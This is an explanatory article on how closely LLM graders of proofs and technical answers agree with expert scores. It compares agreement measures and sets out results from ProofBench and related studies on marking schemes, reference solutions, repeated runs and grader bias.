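# How well AI graders agree with experts on technical reasoning

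## How an AI grader works and how its agreement with experts is measured

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that reads written work and scores it. Researchers use graders on long technical answers such as proofs, physics derivations and exam solutions, mostly to measure how well other language models reason, and sometimes to mark students' work. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. A grader is useful only if its scores are close to those a qualified person would give. Several measures of closeness are in common use, and the same scores can look excellent on one and poor on another.

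### Why a right answer is not enough

The easiest way to check a solution to a technical problem is to compare its final answer with a key, but many mathematics problems have no final answer to compare. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for example, requires a proof that all the digits of certain numbers, written in a certain base, exceed a given bound, and the proof is the whole answer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) presents that problem alongside one from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires finding all pairs of positive integers with some property. A key could be used to check the pairs, but not whether the solver has shown that there are no others.

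A wrong argument can also produce the right answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how graders handle human solutions, includes a student who simplified a function incorrectly and then looked for its minimum on an interval. The wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one, −1/2, so anyone checking only that value would have accepted the answer. The expert read the working and gave the solution 2 points out of 14.

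How often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning depends on the model. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had experts read solutions that had reached the correct final answer. When the proof also had to be correct, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its final-answer accuracy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8%, so a ranking by final answers would have overrated o3. Newer models still make errors on the way to correct answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found a false step in 24 of 154 physics solutions with correct answers, all written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They marked the first false step without judging how much the conclusion depended on it, so some of the 24 errors may have been harmless. The count also can't be compared directly with the figures for proofs, because Yeadon and colleagues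 did not treat a missing justification as an error, though it can be enough to make a proof incorrect.

Someone has to read the argument, and few people are qualified to do it. Grading the 5,062 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus took 13 judges four weeks, even though they gave each proof only a verdict of correct or incorrect and a short justification. All the judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) describes marking by teaching assistants as labour-intensive, with students often waiting one or two weeks to get their work back. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid between 0.16 and 16 US cents per proof for automated grading, depending on the model. The price matters because a research group has to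 grade again every time it changes the model that writes the solutions.

### From problem to score

In *GTBench*, for example, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to grade five language models on 63 problems in graph theory. Graph theory is the study of points (vertices) and the lines between them. One problem is to prove that if every vertex has the same odd number of neighbours, the number of vertices must be even. Nader and colleagues chose GPT-4o over the newer GPT-5 because GPT-5 was one of the models being tested, and a model may favour its own answers.

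A short program inserts the problem, the answer to be graded, and a correct worked solution for comparison into a fixed prompt. The reference solution for this problem is brief: every line has two ends, so the neighbour counts add up to an even number. That sum is also the number of vertices times an odd number, so the number of vertices is even. Under the prompt's instructions, GPT-4o must decide whether the answer is correct. If it decides the answer is incorrect, it must also pick one of five failure types, such as an invented theorem or the right method badly carried out, and add a sentence of explanation. The program reads the verdict from the output and records it.

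Almost every part of this procedure can vary. Some graders get no reference solution and have to work out alone whether the argument holds. Some get a rubric, a set of written criteria for earning and losing credit, or a marking scheme, a rubric for a single problem with points for each required step, as in the work of Ma and colleagues. The order of the reasoning and the verdict also varies. In the GTBench prompt, the verdict comes before the explanation, and since GPT-4o writes from left to right with no hidden reasoning, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. By contrast, the simplest grader in *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had to analyse the proof step by step and find all the errors before giving a score from 0 to 7.

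The scores a grader is allowed to give also affect how closely it can agree with experts. Grayzel's AI graders could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, following a public prompt for olympiad proofs. The human graders also used the marks in between, and an AI grader limited to those four scores cannot exactly match an expert who gives a 3.

Many studies run the grader more than once on the same answer and combine the scores by taking the mean, the median or the most frequent score (a majority vote). The runs can also come from different models. Grayzel had three inexpensive models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, grade 1,000 proofs. A proof passed if it scored 6 or higher. When a pass needed two of the three votes, the panel passed 91% of the proofs that humans had passed, but a quarter of its passes were proofs that humans had failed. When all three models had to agree, it passed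 78% of the proofs that humans had passed, and about one in seven of its passes was wrong. Requiring all three votes mainly changed which kind of mistake the panel made, since overall agreement with the humans only rose from 86.3% to 87.9%.

The grading described here scores one answer at a time. Much of the general literature on AI judges instead studies models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models this way in *Reliability without Validity*. Comparison is less strict than scoring, because the better of two proofs may still be wrong. It is also open to position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first (or second) regardless of content, which cannot occur when a model scores a single answer. Results from one task are therefore only a rough guide to the other.

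An AI grader and an expert can also give the same total score while disagreeing on individual criteria. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), the grader gives each statistics solution three separate marks from 0 to 5, for correctness, for the explanation of the steps and for the reasoning behind the method. Suppose an expert gives 4 for correctness and 1 for explanation, while the grader gives 1 and 4. Both pairs of marks add up to 5, although the two differ by three points on each criterion. Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*, compare marks criterion by criterion because the universities they have in mind use each criterion as evidence about a different learning outcome.

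### Eight answers and nine measures

Suppose that an expert and a grader score the same eight answers on the 0–7 scale of the mathematical olympiads.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Grader score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Grader minus expert | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grader scores every good answer correctly but scores every bad answer too high. Here $e_i$ is the expert's score on answer $i$, $g_i$ is the grader's score, and $\bar e$ and $\bar g$ are their averages over all $n$ answers. The usual measures give the following results.

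| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | share of answers with $g_i = e_i$ | 50% |
| Within-one agreement | share of answers with $\lvert g_i - e_i \rvert \le 1$ | 62.5% |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert g_i - e_i \rvert$ | 0.875 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - e_i)^2}$ | 1.27 |
| Bias | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - e_i)$ | +0.875 |
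| Pearson correlation | $\dfrac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2 \sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}}$ | 0.98 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | $\dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$ | 0.43 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | $1 - \dfrac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - e_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (g_i - e_j)^2}$ | 0.88 |

RMSE squares each error before averaging, so it gives large errors more weight than MAE does. Bias averages the errors with their signs, so a positive value means that the grader is too generous on average. It equals the MAE here only because this grader never scores below the expert. A bias near zero can mean that the scores are accurate, or that generous and harsh errors cancel out.

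Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a rising straight line, whatever its slope and intercept. The best line through these eight points is roughly 1.9 plus 0.72 times the expert score, so a worthless answer gets about 2 and a perfect one about 7. The points sit close to that line, so the correlation is 0.98, and it would stay at 0.98 if the grader added two more points to every score. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the answers, which is nearly perfect. This grader would therefore work well for picking the best of several proofs, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a model has made any progress on hard problems, because it gives the four weak answers 1.75 points too many on average and neither correlation reveals this.

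Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In the formula, $p_o$ is the observed share of matches, here 0.5, and $p_e$ is the share expected if both raters kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random, here 0.125. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plain kappa treats a 0 against a 1 as just as bad as a 0 against a 7, which makes little sense for points. QWK instead weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the scores. In the example, the average squared difference between the two scores for the same answer is 1.625. The same average over all 64 ways of pairing one expert score with one grader score is 13.5. QWK is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second, or 0.88.

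That 0.88 is flattering too, because the eight answers cover the whole scale. Randomly paired scores are therefore far apart, which makes the denominator of QWK large and errors of two points look small. On the four weak answers alone, the same grader's QWK drops to 0.35, while the Pearson correlation is still 0.94. A benchmark of very hard problems, where most attempts fail, is more like those four answers than the full eight.

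Mahdavi and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade olympiad solutions by a dozen models, including itself, in a single pass and with no reference solution. The Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.665, but QWK was only 0.359 and the MAE was 2.3 points out of 7. The human scores were on average 1.87 points from their own mean, so giving every solution the mean score would have produced a smaller error than Gemini's. Giving every solution the most common score would have landed within one point of the human score 56% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini. Gemini mostly erred by overscoring work that deserved between 0 and 4. It graded good solutions well and separated correct from incorrect solutions quite reliably.

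*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 graders for both correlation and agreement on question answering, an easier task than checking proofs. Graders first had to reach a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, and 36 did. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with the human annotators, as measured by kappa, about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another.

Kappa and related statistics can also make an accurate grader look poor. In the exam study by Tonmoy and colleagues, the best single grader had a QWK of only 0.27 on a question about fisheries, although it was off by an average of 0.12 marks. Students had earned 92% of the available marks in that subject, which probably explains the low QWK, although the sample was only 18 marks. When nearly all marks are high, randomly paired marks are also close together, so even tiny errors look large by comparison. Within-one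 agreement is uninformative for some criteria in the same study, because a grader can't be off by more than one mark on a criterion worth one mark.

Raw agreement is least informative when a pass mark turns the scores into pass/fail verdicts. On Grayzel's 1,000 proofs, a rule that fails everything without reading it agrees with the humans 66% of the time. On the sample of 200 that he used to compare expensive models, the same rule reaches 71.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model, reached 85.5%, which is 14 percentage points higher. Kappa gives a fairer comparison, at 0.68 for Claude and 0 for the rule. Some studies also split the errors by direction. The leniency rate is the share of expert-failed answers that the grader passes, and the harshness rate is the share of expert-passed answers that the grader fails. In the eight-answer example, a pass mark of 6 would hide the overscoring because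 the expert and the grader pass the same three answers, while a pass mark of 4 would give a leniency rate of 25%.

### How well experts agree with each other

All these measures treat the expert score as correct, but experts also disagree with each other, so careful studies use more than one expert. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an early test of language models on olympiad proofs, two people graded every solution independently, following the IMO's practice. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus grade for each solution.

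Expert-expert agreement is measured from the experts' independent grades, before any discussion. It is the natural standard of comparison for an AI grader, and GTBench shows how important it is. Eleven of its problems ask for graduate-level proofs. The models answered each problem twice, once with only the question as the prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three experienced university teachers graded all the answers without knowing which model had written them, first as 0, 0.5 or 1 and then as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o also gave its own verdicts. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair.

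| Pair | Bare question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Expert 1 and GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Expert 2 and GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Expert 3 and GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A kappa of about 0.5 between expert and grader should be compared with the kappa among the experts themselves. On answers to the bare question, the experts averaged 0.68 with each other, and the grader fell well short of that. On the step-by-step answers, the experts averaged 0.61 with each other and the grader averaged 0.57 with them, a very small difference. Expert 2 agreed more closely with GPT-4o than with either of the other experts. The grader would have looked about as good as a human if the study had used only experts 2 and 3, and much worse if it had used only experts 1 and 3.

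Eleven problems and five models make only 55 answers in each column, so a few changed verdicts would move any of the kappas noticeably. Nader and colleagues stress that GPT-4o was too generous to some models and too harsh on others, but this pattern also rests on few answers. GPT-4o marked 82% of GPT-5's proofs correct, and the experts marked 81% correct. It passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's answers to the bare question, where the experts passed 12%. It passed none of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's step-by-step answers, where the experts passed 18%; those answers averaged 7,600 words, and the experts also had trouble finding the argument in them. Each of these last two gaps comes to about two proofs out of eleven. The direction of the bias is plausible in each case, which is a reason to check bias separately for each source of answers, but there are too few proofs to estimate its size.

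How often experts agree also depends on what they are judging. In the pilot for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, and only 43% of the time on which step held the first error. A grader that matches an expert on the exact step half the time may therefore be doing as well as can be expected, but 50% agreement on the final answer would be very poor.

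Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on whole proofs, and report 90.4% agreement on the proofs that both judges read, about a tenth of the corpus. If the judges err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, which clearer instructions would not have prevented. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct. If the double-read proofs had the same mix, chance alone would produce agreement of around 51%, and 90.4% would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.8.

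A grader can score above the expert-expert figure without being better than an expert. Tonmoy and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one examiner's marks for handwritten exam answers. On new answers, its QWK with that examiner was 0.727, while the average QWK among three human markers, including the examiner, was 0.551. The model had learned the examiner's habits from 1,483 examples, whereas the two other markers had only the rubric. Tonmoy and colleagues interpret the result as calibration to the examiner. A milder version of this problem arises whenever the expert score is a consensus. Discussion removes some of each expert's mistakes, so the consensus is more consistent than either expert's own scores, and a grader can match it more easily than one expert can match the other.

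### Consistency is not agreement

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an AI grader may give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 6 on the next. Test–retest reliability measures how consistent a grader's scores are over repeated runs. It is simple to measure because it requires no experts, but it is easy to mistake for accuracy.

Norman and colleagues supply the clearest counterexample. The most repeatable of their graders was Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons that includes mathematics and coding, was 0.289, among the lowest in the study. Part of the explanation is position bias. On a scale where 0 means that the order of the two answers makes no difference and 0.5 means that the grader always picks the same slot, Qwen 3 8B stood at 0.192, the worst of the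 21 models. A grader that always chose the first answer would have perfect test–retest reliability. (The same paper reports that raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on another benchmark, MT-Bench. Its raw figure leaves out the cases that humans had called a tie, so correction for chance accounts for only part of that gap.)

Measures of consistency can diverge, just as measures of agreement do. Tonmoy and colleagues ran their trained graders five times on each answer with the randomness turned up. The intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between answers with the variation between runs, was between 0.79 and 0.87 for the three main models, which most readers would take as a sign of good reliability. Yet only 36% to 50% of the individual marks were identical in all five runs. This hardly matters for a class average, but it does matter for a student whose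 mark changes from run to run.

Turning the randomness off, or taking a majority vote over many runs, makes a grader more consistent but doesn't correct an error it makes every time. If the grader in the eight-answer example returned the same scores on a hundred runs, it would be perfectly consistent, but its bias would still be +0.875. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for a sound grader. It must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and change its verdict when a small edit does. Among graders matched for consistency, the score for keeping the verdict was 0.945 and the score for changing it was 0.319. The ability to change the verdict matters more in a long proof, where one altered line can make a valid argument invalid.

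## ProofBench: reference solutions, marking schemes and repeated grading

The material a grader receives alongside a proof can matter as much as the choice of model. Ma and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025. The competitions include the IMO, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Three models each wrote one proof per problem: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Human experts then scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

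The project had five experts, all with experience of the Putnam or a national olympiad, and three of them graded ProofBench. About 41% of the proofs were scored by more than one expert, and those scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. When two scores differed by more than a point, the experts discussed the proof until they agreed. They worked together in meeting rooms and could look at an AI-generated judgment before choosing a score, so their scores may be closer to each other, and to an AI grader's, than independent scores would be.

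Most of the proofs were bad. Every model scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems, and the average expert score was about 2.4. A grader that gave every proof a 0 would therefore have an MAE of about 2.4, which is a useful baseline.

### A marking scheme for one problem

For each problem, the experts graded with a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the problem and its official solution. The prompt required a list of checkpoints worth 7 points in total, with at least 4 for the main idea, plus lists of arguments that earn nothing and of deductions. In a trial, two experts rated 36 of these schemes from 0 to 3, and both gave at least a 2 to all but one. They complained that many schemes gave credit for merely stating a lemma, and that most assigned points according to the steps of the official solution, so a weaker but genuine result reached by another route could earn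 nothing.

Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO shows what a marking scheme looks like. It concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. The solver is told that, for some $k < n$, every real divisor of $P$ of degree $k$ has at least one zero coefficient, and must prove that $P$ has a nonreal root. The official solution is a proof by contradiction that starts by assuming all the roots are real.

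| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Show that it is enough to treat the case $n = k + 1$. | 1 |
| Divide $P$ by each of its $n$ linear factors. Each of the $n$ results has a zero coefficient somewhere in the $n - 2$ middle positions, so two of them have a zero in the same position. | 2 |
| Compare those two results to show that a smaller polynomial dividing both has two neighbouring zero coefficients. | 2 |
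| Prove that a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have all its roots real and distinct. | 2 |

The deductions cap the score at 3 if the proof stops after the second checkpoint, at 5 if the last lemma has a flawed proof, and at 6 if the solver doesn't justify the first step. Stating theorems without using them earns nothing, and neither does working through specific examples.

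Without the scheme, a grader has to work out how far the second checkpoint is from a complete proof. Ma and colleagues' prompt for that case has only a general scale, on which 3 or 4 means partial progress and 5 or 6 means a largely correct proof. The experts were told to treat the scheme as a detailed reference and to give credit for valid proofs that took a different route.

### What each kind of context adds

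Ma and colleagues had each grader score the proofs with no extra material, with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. The table gives the MAE for eight models. The results for the last two come from a supplementary test.

| Grader | Neither | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
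| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.631 | 1.860 | 1.351 | 1.531 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.945 | 3.194 | 3.189 | 3.212 |

With no extra material, the last four graders had larger errors than a rule that gives every proof a 0. A reference solution barely helped R1, but a marking scheme cut its error by more than half. GPT-4o improved with each kind of material but remained far behind, and Llama graded very poorly in every setting.

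Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the context, but their table supports a weaker claim. R1 with a marking scheme was more accurate than o3 with a reference solution, and much more accurate than o3 with no context. The five strongest reasoning models in the main test (the first five rows) differed by up to 1.16 points with no context but only 0.28 with a marking scheme, so choosing among those five matters much less once they have a scheme.

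Only o3 clearly did better with both a reference solution and a marking scheme than with the scheme alone, but the instructions also differed. The scheme-only prompt requires the grader to follow the scheme exactly, while the prompt with both describes it as "advisory guidance, not a script". Ma and colleagues also tried a strict prompt with both, which is a fairer comparison. Its errors were 1.095 for o3, 1.231 for Gemini and 1.266 for o4-mini, all slightly worse than with the scheme alone, though the differences are well within the margin of error. A reference solution seems to add little once a grader has a marking scheme, and o3's gain may come from the flexible wording.

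Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, found much the same when they needed a grader to train a small proof-writing model. Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme slightly raised the error in all three set-ups they tried, but they measured error against Gemini 3 Pro's grades because they had no expert scores for those proofs. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found the opposite on a computer-science exam. Removing the reference solution raised a Gemini 3 Flash grader's average error from 1.23 to 1.63 marks, while removing the rubric's breakdown of marks made almost no difference.

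Missing context harms grading most on weak proofs. For proofs that scored 0 to 2, o3 with no context gave 1.7 points too many on average. For proofs that scored 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer on average than the grader with both kinds of material. Lack of context therefore pushed o3's scores toward the middle of the scale.

With no context, o3 also overscored by 1.4 points on average on problems it couldn't solve itself, meaning those where its own proof scored 2 or less. This makes sense, since a model that can't find a proof will struggle to judge how close another attempt comes. In one case, a proof by o3 for a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some of the relevant values. The grader with context spotted the error and gave the proof 1 point, while the grader without context called it essentially correct and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which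 the two graders disagreed most and found that 80% of them combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

Most of the problems appeared before the models' training data ended, and the models wrote better proofs for these than for newer ones. The models may have seen some of the official solutions in training. If so, a grader with no context was sometimes relying on a solution it remembered, and its error on new problems could be larger than the error shown in the table.

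### The grader sees the experts' marking scheme

The experiment's main weakness is that the graders saw the same marking schemes the experts had used. Part of their accuracy could come from knowing how the experts had divided the points rather than from understanding the proof.

Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the schemes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new set from the same prompt, the error of the o3 grader with both kinds of material rose from 0.964 to 1.156. With schemes written by o3, it rose to 1.196. Gemini had also written the original schemes, so its new ones should be about as good on average, and most of the 0.19 increase they produced probably comes from the loss of the shared scheme.

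With a reference solution alone, o3's error was 1.330. Adding new schemes reduced it by between a third and a half as much as adding the experts' schemes did. Someone who writes a scheme for the grader and compares the grader's scores with those of experts who never saw that scheme should expect an error nearer 1.2 than 0.96. In a real competition, though, all the markers work from one scheme, and an AI grader that joined them would have it too, so 0.96 is the relevant figure for that use.

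### Strict and flexible instructions

Ma and colleagues compared three sets of instructions, each with both kinds of material in the prompt. The flexible version lets the grader match an unusual but valid argument to equivalent checkpoints. The strict version requires it to follow the scheme, and the basic version gives little guidance. Each cell below shows the MAE, then the bias.

| Grader | Flexible | Strict | Basic |
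|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 (−0.01) | 1.095 (−0.30) | 1.039 (+0.17) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 (+0.63) | 1.231 (+0.32) | 1.424 (+0.83) |
| o4-mini | 1.367 (+0.76) | 1.266 (+0.40) | 1.360 (+0.72) |

Flexible instructions worked best for o3, and strict ones for Gemini and o4-mini. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can be trusted to adapt the scheme, while a weaker one needs firmer guidance. The bias figures suggest a simpler explanation. Strict instructions produced average scores 0.30 to 0.37 points lower than flexible ones for all three graders. This helped Gemini and o4-mini, which were too generous, and hurt o3, which already had almost no bias.

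The strict prompt also made all three graders slightly worse at ranking the proofs for a given problem. Ma and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of proofs the grader and the experts put in the same order. The measure is noisy with only three proofs per problem, but there is no sign in it that strict instructions helped any grader tell good proofs from bad ones.

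The strict prompt does seem to have helped a smaller model. Qu and colleagues tried versions of the same two prompts with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 438 solutions with human grades. Before comparing scores, they subtracted each rater's average for the problem, so a grader could not gain just by lowering all its scores. The error was still smaller with the strict prompt, at 1.21 compared with 1.43 for the other prompt.

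### Grading in stages

Ma and colleagues tested splitting the grading into separate calls. The model first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its errors, then uses that list to choose a score. The grading error fell from 1.367 to 1.245 for o4-mini and from 1.357 to 1.299 for R1, but rose from 0.964 to 1.065 for o3. As with the strict prompt, the graders that improved were the two that had been too generous, and the extra step reduced their bias.

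A three-step version asked the model to grade the proof, criticise its own grade and then give a final verdict. For o3, the error was 1.107 after the first step, 1.055 after the criticism and 1.058 after the verdict. For o4-mini, the error was slightly larger at the end than at the start. With o3, neither version did better than a single call.

Checking a proof one step at a time can make a grader reject more correct proofs, because a long proof gives it many chances to reject something harmless. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), a different group led by another Mahdavi, tested this on the ProofBench proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, counting a score of 6 or more as correct. They had GPT-OSS-120B divide each proof into steps, judge each step separately, and accept the proof only if every step passed. It accepted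 36% of the correct proofs, compared with 79% when it judged each proof as a whole.

In *RefGrader*, also from October 2025, multi-step workflows beat a single call by a wide margin, which seems to contradict all this. Mahdavi and colleagues collected reference solutions from an online forum for olympiad problems and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for every step. The model groups the solutions by method and picks the group closest to the proof it is grading. It then breaks the chosen solution into main ideas, divides 7 points among them, and grades the proof with the resulting rubric. The versions of the workflow differ mainly in how they divide the points. One gives more to ideas that are hard to think of, and another gives points for each intermediate result the proof reaches.

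These workflows beat a single-call grader that had seen only the problem, the proof and a general description of the 0–7 scale, which corresponds to the "neither" column in ProofBench. ProofBench compared multi-step grading with a single call that already had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Much of the workflows' job is to produce those two things.

The two studies agree well when the results are arranged by the material Gemini 2.5 Pro had for grading. The table gives the MAE on ProofBench and on RefGrader's two datasets, one of solutions from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, and one of solutions to IMO shortlist problems. The ranges in the last row cover four versions of the workflow.

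| Material | ProofBench | RefGrader, MathArena | RefGrader, IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.11 | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference solution added | 1.91 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and scheme or rubric | 1.34 | 1.26–1.50 | 1.19–1.36 |

In all three columns, a reference solution helps a little and the division of points helps much more. ProofBench got its result in the last row with a single call to the grader. RefGrader's workflow also uses one call for the grading itself, with the reference solution and the finished rubric. The weak baseline therefore probably explains most of the apparent conflict, but it may not explain all of it, because Mahdavi and colleagues had no separate baseline that graded with a ready-made marking scheme. Choosing a reference that matches the solver's method could also have helped, and ProofBench didn't test that.

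RefGrader also partly addresses the worry about shared marking schemes. The human graders had never seen the rubrics Gemini derived, and for the shortlist problems they had used only a general four-point scale, so the rubrics couldn't have helped by revealing how the experts divided the points. Adding a rubric to the reference solution still cut the error by 0.77 to 1.01 points on MathArena and by 0.22 to 0.39 on the shortlist.

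Rubrics may help less when the grader only has to pass or fail a proof. When Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller Qwen model the marking schemes for the ProofBench proofs, both models' verdicts improved, especially Qwen's. On another set of proofs, mostly from MathArena, a rubric made little difference to either model. This fits RefGrader's finding that a grader with no context can recognise most complete proofs and has trouble mainly with partial credit.

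### Repeated runs and the remaining errors

Ma and colleagues ran the o3 grader five times with both kinds of material and the flexible prompt, then combined the scores in three ways.

| Score used | MAE | RMSE | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run (average of five) | 0.981 | 1.265 | 75.5% |
| Mean of five runs | 0.940 | 1.169 | 69.7% |
| Median of five runs | 0.926 | 1.185 | 77.7% |
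| Most frequent score | 0.926 | 1.186 | 75.6% |

ProofGrader is the version that takes the median of the runs. The mean had the smallest RMSE and ranked the proofs best, but it did worst on within-one agreement because it often isn't a whole number. If the expert gives a 3 and the five runs give 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the median, 4, is within one point of the expert's grade, but the mean, 4.2, is not.

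Averaging repeated runs gives modest gains. A rough calculation from the RMSE figures suggests that run-to-run variation accounts for about 18% of a single run's squared error, so averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the RMSE only to about 1.14.

RefGrader similarly found that averaging repeated runs of one workflow gave no consistent improvement, but averaging four different workflows reduced the error on the shortlist problems to 1.11, compared with 1.19 for the best single workflow. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 incorrect proofs of two hard USAMO problems, and it accepted seven. Neither a majority vote over five runs nor a reference solution fixed this. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* later retested the settings with and without context on proofs with planted errors, using a majority vote over 16 runs.

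ProofGrader's median score was within a point of the expert score for 77.7% of the proofs, compared with 87.5% for pairs of experts. The comparison is approximate because fewer than half of the proofs had scores from more than one expert. ProofGrader was more than a point too generous on 10.8% of the proofs and more than a point too harsh on 12.2%, so its bias is near zero because these errors cancel out.

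To see what was going wrong, Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. Some of the overscored proofs closely followed the structure of the marking scheme but relied on a false claim. Others used elaborate methods without checking that they applied. In one of these, Gemini based its argument on a height function without verifying that certain paths could not cross.

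Many of the proofs that ProofGrader scored lower than the experts did had a flaw that the experts thought minor or irrelevant. R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, then started again and gave a valid proof. The experts graded the final argument, while ProofGrader also penalised the false start. In another case, o3 mislabelled a point in a geometry proof, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the label as unjustified.

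Accuracy also depends on which models wrote the proofs. On 36 of the problems, Ma and colleagues collected expert scores for proofs by two small models, and about 70% of these proofs received a 0. ProofGrader's error on them was 0.431. Giving every proof a 0 would have produced an error of about 0.85, so ProofGrader's error is low largely because these proofs were easy to grade. GPT-4o's error on the same proofs was 2.458, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

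The source of a proof needs more careful attention when the same model wrote and graded it. The next table shows the bias of three graders on proofs from each source, with both the reference solution and the marking scheme in the prompt.

| Grader | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

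Each grader had its largest MAE on its own proofs (1.12 for o3, 1.62 for Gemini and 1.50 for R1). Gemini and R1 considerably overscored their own proofs, while o3 was too harsh on its own. Graders favoring their own work doesn't explain all of this, since all three were generous to Gemini's proofs. After adjusting for how generous each grader was overall and how generously the three treated each set of proofs, o3 gave its own proofs an extra 0.18 points, Gemini 0.36 and R1 0.23. These differences are small and are based on 145 proofs from each source. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, made a similar adjustment using a regression and found a negligible preference for proofs from the grader's own model family.

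### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

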